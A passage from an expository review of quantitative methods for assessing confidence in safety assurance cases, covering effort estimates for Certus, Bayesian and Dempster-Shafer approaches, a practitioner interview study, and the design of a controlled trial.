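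If both claims had been necessary, the assessor would have used multiplication, giving a belief in the pair of about 0.32, compared with 0.95 for the supported claim alone, and an uncertainty of about 0.68. Whether the calculation registers the gap therefore depends on how the assessor labelled that step. Herd and colleagues tried the method only on this small argument. They acknowledge that their rules assume independent evidence, which real projects often lack, and that larger arguments require many more judgements about links.

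### The effort involved

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how long such judgements would take by counting the decisions that each of three methods requires, without timing anyone. They modelled an argument as a regular tree and based its size on six published cases with an average of 370 elements. One of the methods was their own, Certus, in which assessors describe belief in words and write rules for combining it.

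| Method, for an argument with about 357 elements | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |

The average case assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five. Diemert and Weber also assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a step takes half a minute, and they say these times come from intuition. With 132 pieces of evidence, the five-minute judgements account for 11 of Certus's 13 hours. They also explain most of the gap between the methods, because the Dempster-Shafer method requires two judgements about each piece of evidence and the others require one.

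A reviewer may be able to confirm in five minutes that someone signed a document, but would need longer to decide how far the factory's incomplete training record weakens the case for its detector. If each judgement took an hour, Certus would take about 134 hours. But the study suggests that the arithmetic isn't the main obstacle, since most of the time goes into judging evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do anyway.

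### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety and security cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. At most two had used Bayesian networks, and at most two Dempster-Shafer theory.

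They generally preferred methods without numbers. They described several barriers to assessing confidence, including the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that were hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

One participant's company had already produced several safety cases for its product when it began to look systematically for reasons to doubt them. It found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is better evidence than a preference because the search revealed specific gaps. But it is one person's account, and any other thorough review might have found the same problems. Another participant thought people put too much faith in peer review.

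Diemert and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, so the sample may not represent the field. The interviews also can't show which methods are accurate. Few participants had tried the calculations, and their distrust may come partly from unfamiliarity.

### What a controlled trial would have to measure

Only two of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined came with a study of people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate short arguments, adjusted their formulas to fit the answers, and then measured how well the formulas matched the same answers. The formulas were off by about 0.7 to 1.1 categories, roughly as much as the students' ratings varied when they repeated the task. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Neither study tested whether a calculation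 helps anyone notice missing evidence.

Graydon and Holloway want researchers to show that different people get similar results from the same argument, that different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and that systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Similar results alone prove little, because a method that always gave medium confidence would also produce them.

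Researchers could extend the proposed experiment with simulated person detectors to test this. Some safety cases would lack important evidence, some would lack trivial evidence, and the rest would be complete. The researchers would randomly assign assessors to review the cases with or without a calculation, and record:

- how many of the important gaps each group found, and how often it raised alarms about complete cases;
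- how far the final confidence figure fell, compared with how much worse the detectors without that evidence performed;
- how much the figure changed when another assessor did the calculation, or when the researchers divided the same argument differently;
- which detectors each group would have released, and how many of those met their target.

The test must include complete cases, because multiplying a hundred confidences gives a low figure whether or not any evidence is missing. A third group should just report the claim with the least support. If that group did as well as the one using the calculation, the formulas would not be needed to find gaps.

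If assessors found 50% of the important gaps by review alone and 70% with a calculation, the trial would need about 93 independent reviews in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the groups should get the same amount of time, because a group that had an extra 13 hours with the evidence might find more gaps just by looking for longer.
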